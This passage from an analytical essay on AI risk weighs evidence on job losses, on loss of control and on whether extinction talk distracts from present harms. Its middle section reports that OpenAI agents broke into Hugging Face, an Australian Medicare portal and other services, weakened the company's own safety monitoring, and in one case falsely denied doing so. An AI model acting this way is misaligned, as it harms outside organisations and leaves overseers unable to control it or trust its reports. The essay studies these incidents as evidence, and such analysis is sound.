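So far, these results support concern about young workers in particular occupations more than fear of mass unemployment. Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, and counting reduced hiring as well as dismissals, would help settle the argument more than another total of layoff announcements. If adopters cut staff much faster and those workers stayed unemployed, people who regard AI as an ordinary technology should expect a harder transition. People who predict mass displacement should push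 their dates back or lower their estimates if employment at the adopters held up for several more years.

### The OpenAI agent incidents

The most important new evidence on loss of control comes from OpenAI's own 2026 disclosures. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July also reached four other public services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026).

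Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the company's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and searched the site for weaknesses before that breach, as early as May. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

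By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them critical. It had not discovered or disclosed those two until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

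On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

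These incidents show that AI systems can act against their operators' wishes. OpenAI did not want its agents to enter a government's health portal or another company's network. An agent can do damage without any motive of its own if it persists with its task and ignores a boundary.

The disclosures also show that people can be slow to notice a problem. Until they do, the off switch that the House shutdown bill would require is of little use.

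The incidents are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. None of these agents came close to superintelligence, and people regained control afterwards. They are relevant mainly to the premises that a system's goals may differ from its makers' and that it may resist correction. Even for those premises, the evidence is indirect, because an agent that oversteps while pursuing an assigned goal is different from one that pursues a rival goal. The cases in which agents weakened monitoring come closest to resistance.

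Suppose someone had given each of the four premises a 50% chance, which makes the conclusion about 6% likely. If the incidents persuaded that person to raise the two premises about goals and resistance to 80% each, the result would be

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16

or 16%. That is a large change, but it still depends mostly on the two premises that the incidents did not test.

The disclosures also don't provide a rate. OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number of tasks, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether such behaviour is becoming more or less common. Other developers may have had fewer incidents, or may have looked for them less carefully. Requiring developers to report both incidents and the amount of agent use would help.

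A sceptic should take the existential-risk argument more seriously if an agent kept running for weeks while its developer tried to stop it, especially on computers the developer did not control. Evidence that should reassure someone who fears extinction is harder to identify. Several years of falling incident rates, checked by outside examiners while agents became more capable, would be good evidence against careless overreach, but a system hiding its intentions would produce the same record. Someone with that fear could reasonably ask for a reliable way to find out what goal a model has learned, and should worry less if researchers developed one and found nothing alarming in the strongest models.

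### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

People who work on bias, fraud or workers' rights often complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none.

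The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job loss. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

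This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It doesn't test the effect of months of news coverage or show how legislatures divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

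*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds gaps in one version of the complaint, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from real harm. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

Legislators' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether concern about catastrophic risk crowds out action on AI's other harms. Congress has passed a law against sexual deepfakes but none on catastrophic risk. The EU began enforcing its duties for the most capable models just after postponing its rules on hiring and credit. That timing looks like crowding out, but the EU's stated reasons for the delay have no obvious connection with fear of extinction.

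Budgets and staff records would be better than surveys for testing the complaint that attention to existential risk diverts effort from current harms. The complaint would have some truth if agencies that took on catastrophic risk then moved investigators away from discrimination or fraud cases. If states that passed frontier-model laws went on to pass and enforce as many rules on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots as similar states without them, critics should drop this objection and judge the existential-risk argument on its merits.
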